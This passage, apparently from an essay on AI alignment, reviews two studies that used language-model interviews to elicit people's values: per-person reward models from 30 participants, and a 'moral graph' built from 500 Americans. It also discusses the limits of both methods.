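Two research groups have tried modest forms of reflection with real people. One group, Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, used a language model to interview people about how an AI agent should behave. Each person criticised examples of the agent's behaviour and worked out what they cared about. A second language model then read the conversation and judged new examples on that person's behalf. The researchers ran two studies with 30 participants in total, one about respectful behaviour and the other about ethical decisions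 by self-driving cars. Models that read the reflective conversations made judgements 9–12% more accurate than those of similar models that did not.

The improvement is encouraging for such a short process, though 30 people is a small sample. The method also gives each person a separate reward model, so it does not average a minority's views with everyone else's. But accuracy here means agreement with the participants' own judgements. The result shows that the conversation helped a machine predict what they thought, but it cannot show whether they would think the same after a year or after talking to a different interviewer.

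Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024) tried to record which values people consider wiser than others. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and asked how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about an abortion. A language model talked with each participant to find the value behind their first opinion and wrote a short description of it. Participants then saw pairs of values, with a story about someone who had moved from one to the other, and said whether that person had become wiser. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which an arrow points from one value to another that people consider wiser.

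Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if it did not rank their own value as the wisest. Values that came from relevant experience, such as those of women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone deciding in advance who counted as an expert.

Such a graph can record that people see one value as an improvement on another without giving either a number, so their values need not fit a utility function. It also gives a limited answer to which changes are improvements, because people judge each step by their current views. That keeps the distance short in Yudkowsky's sense, but a chain of steps that each look wise could still lead to values that the people at the start would reject. In both trials a language model led the conversation, so the recorded values may depend partly on its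 questions.
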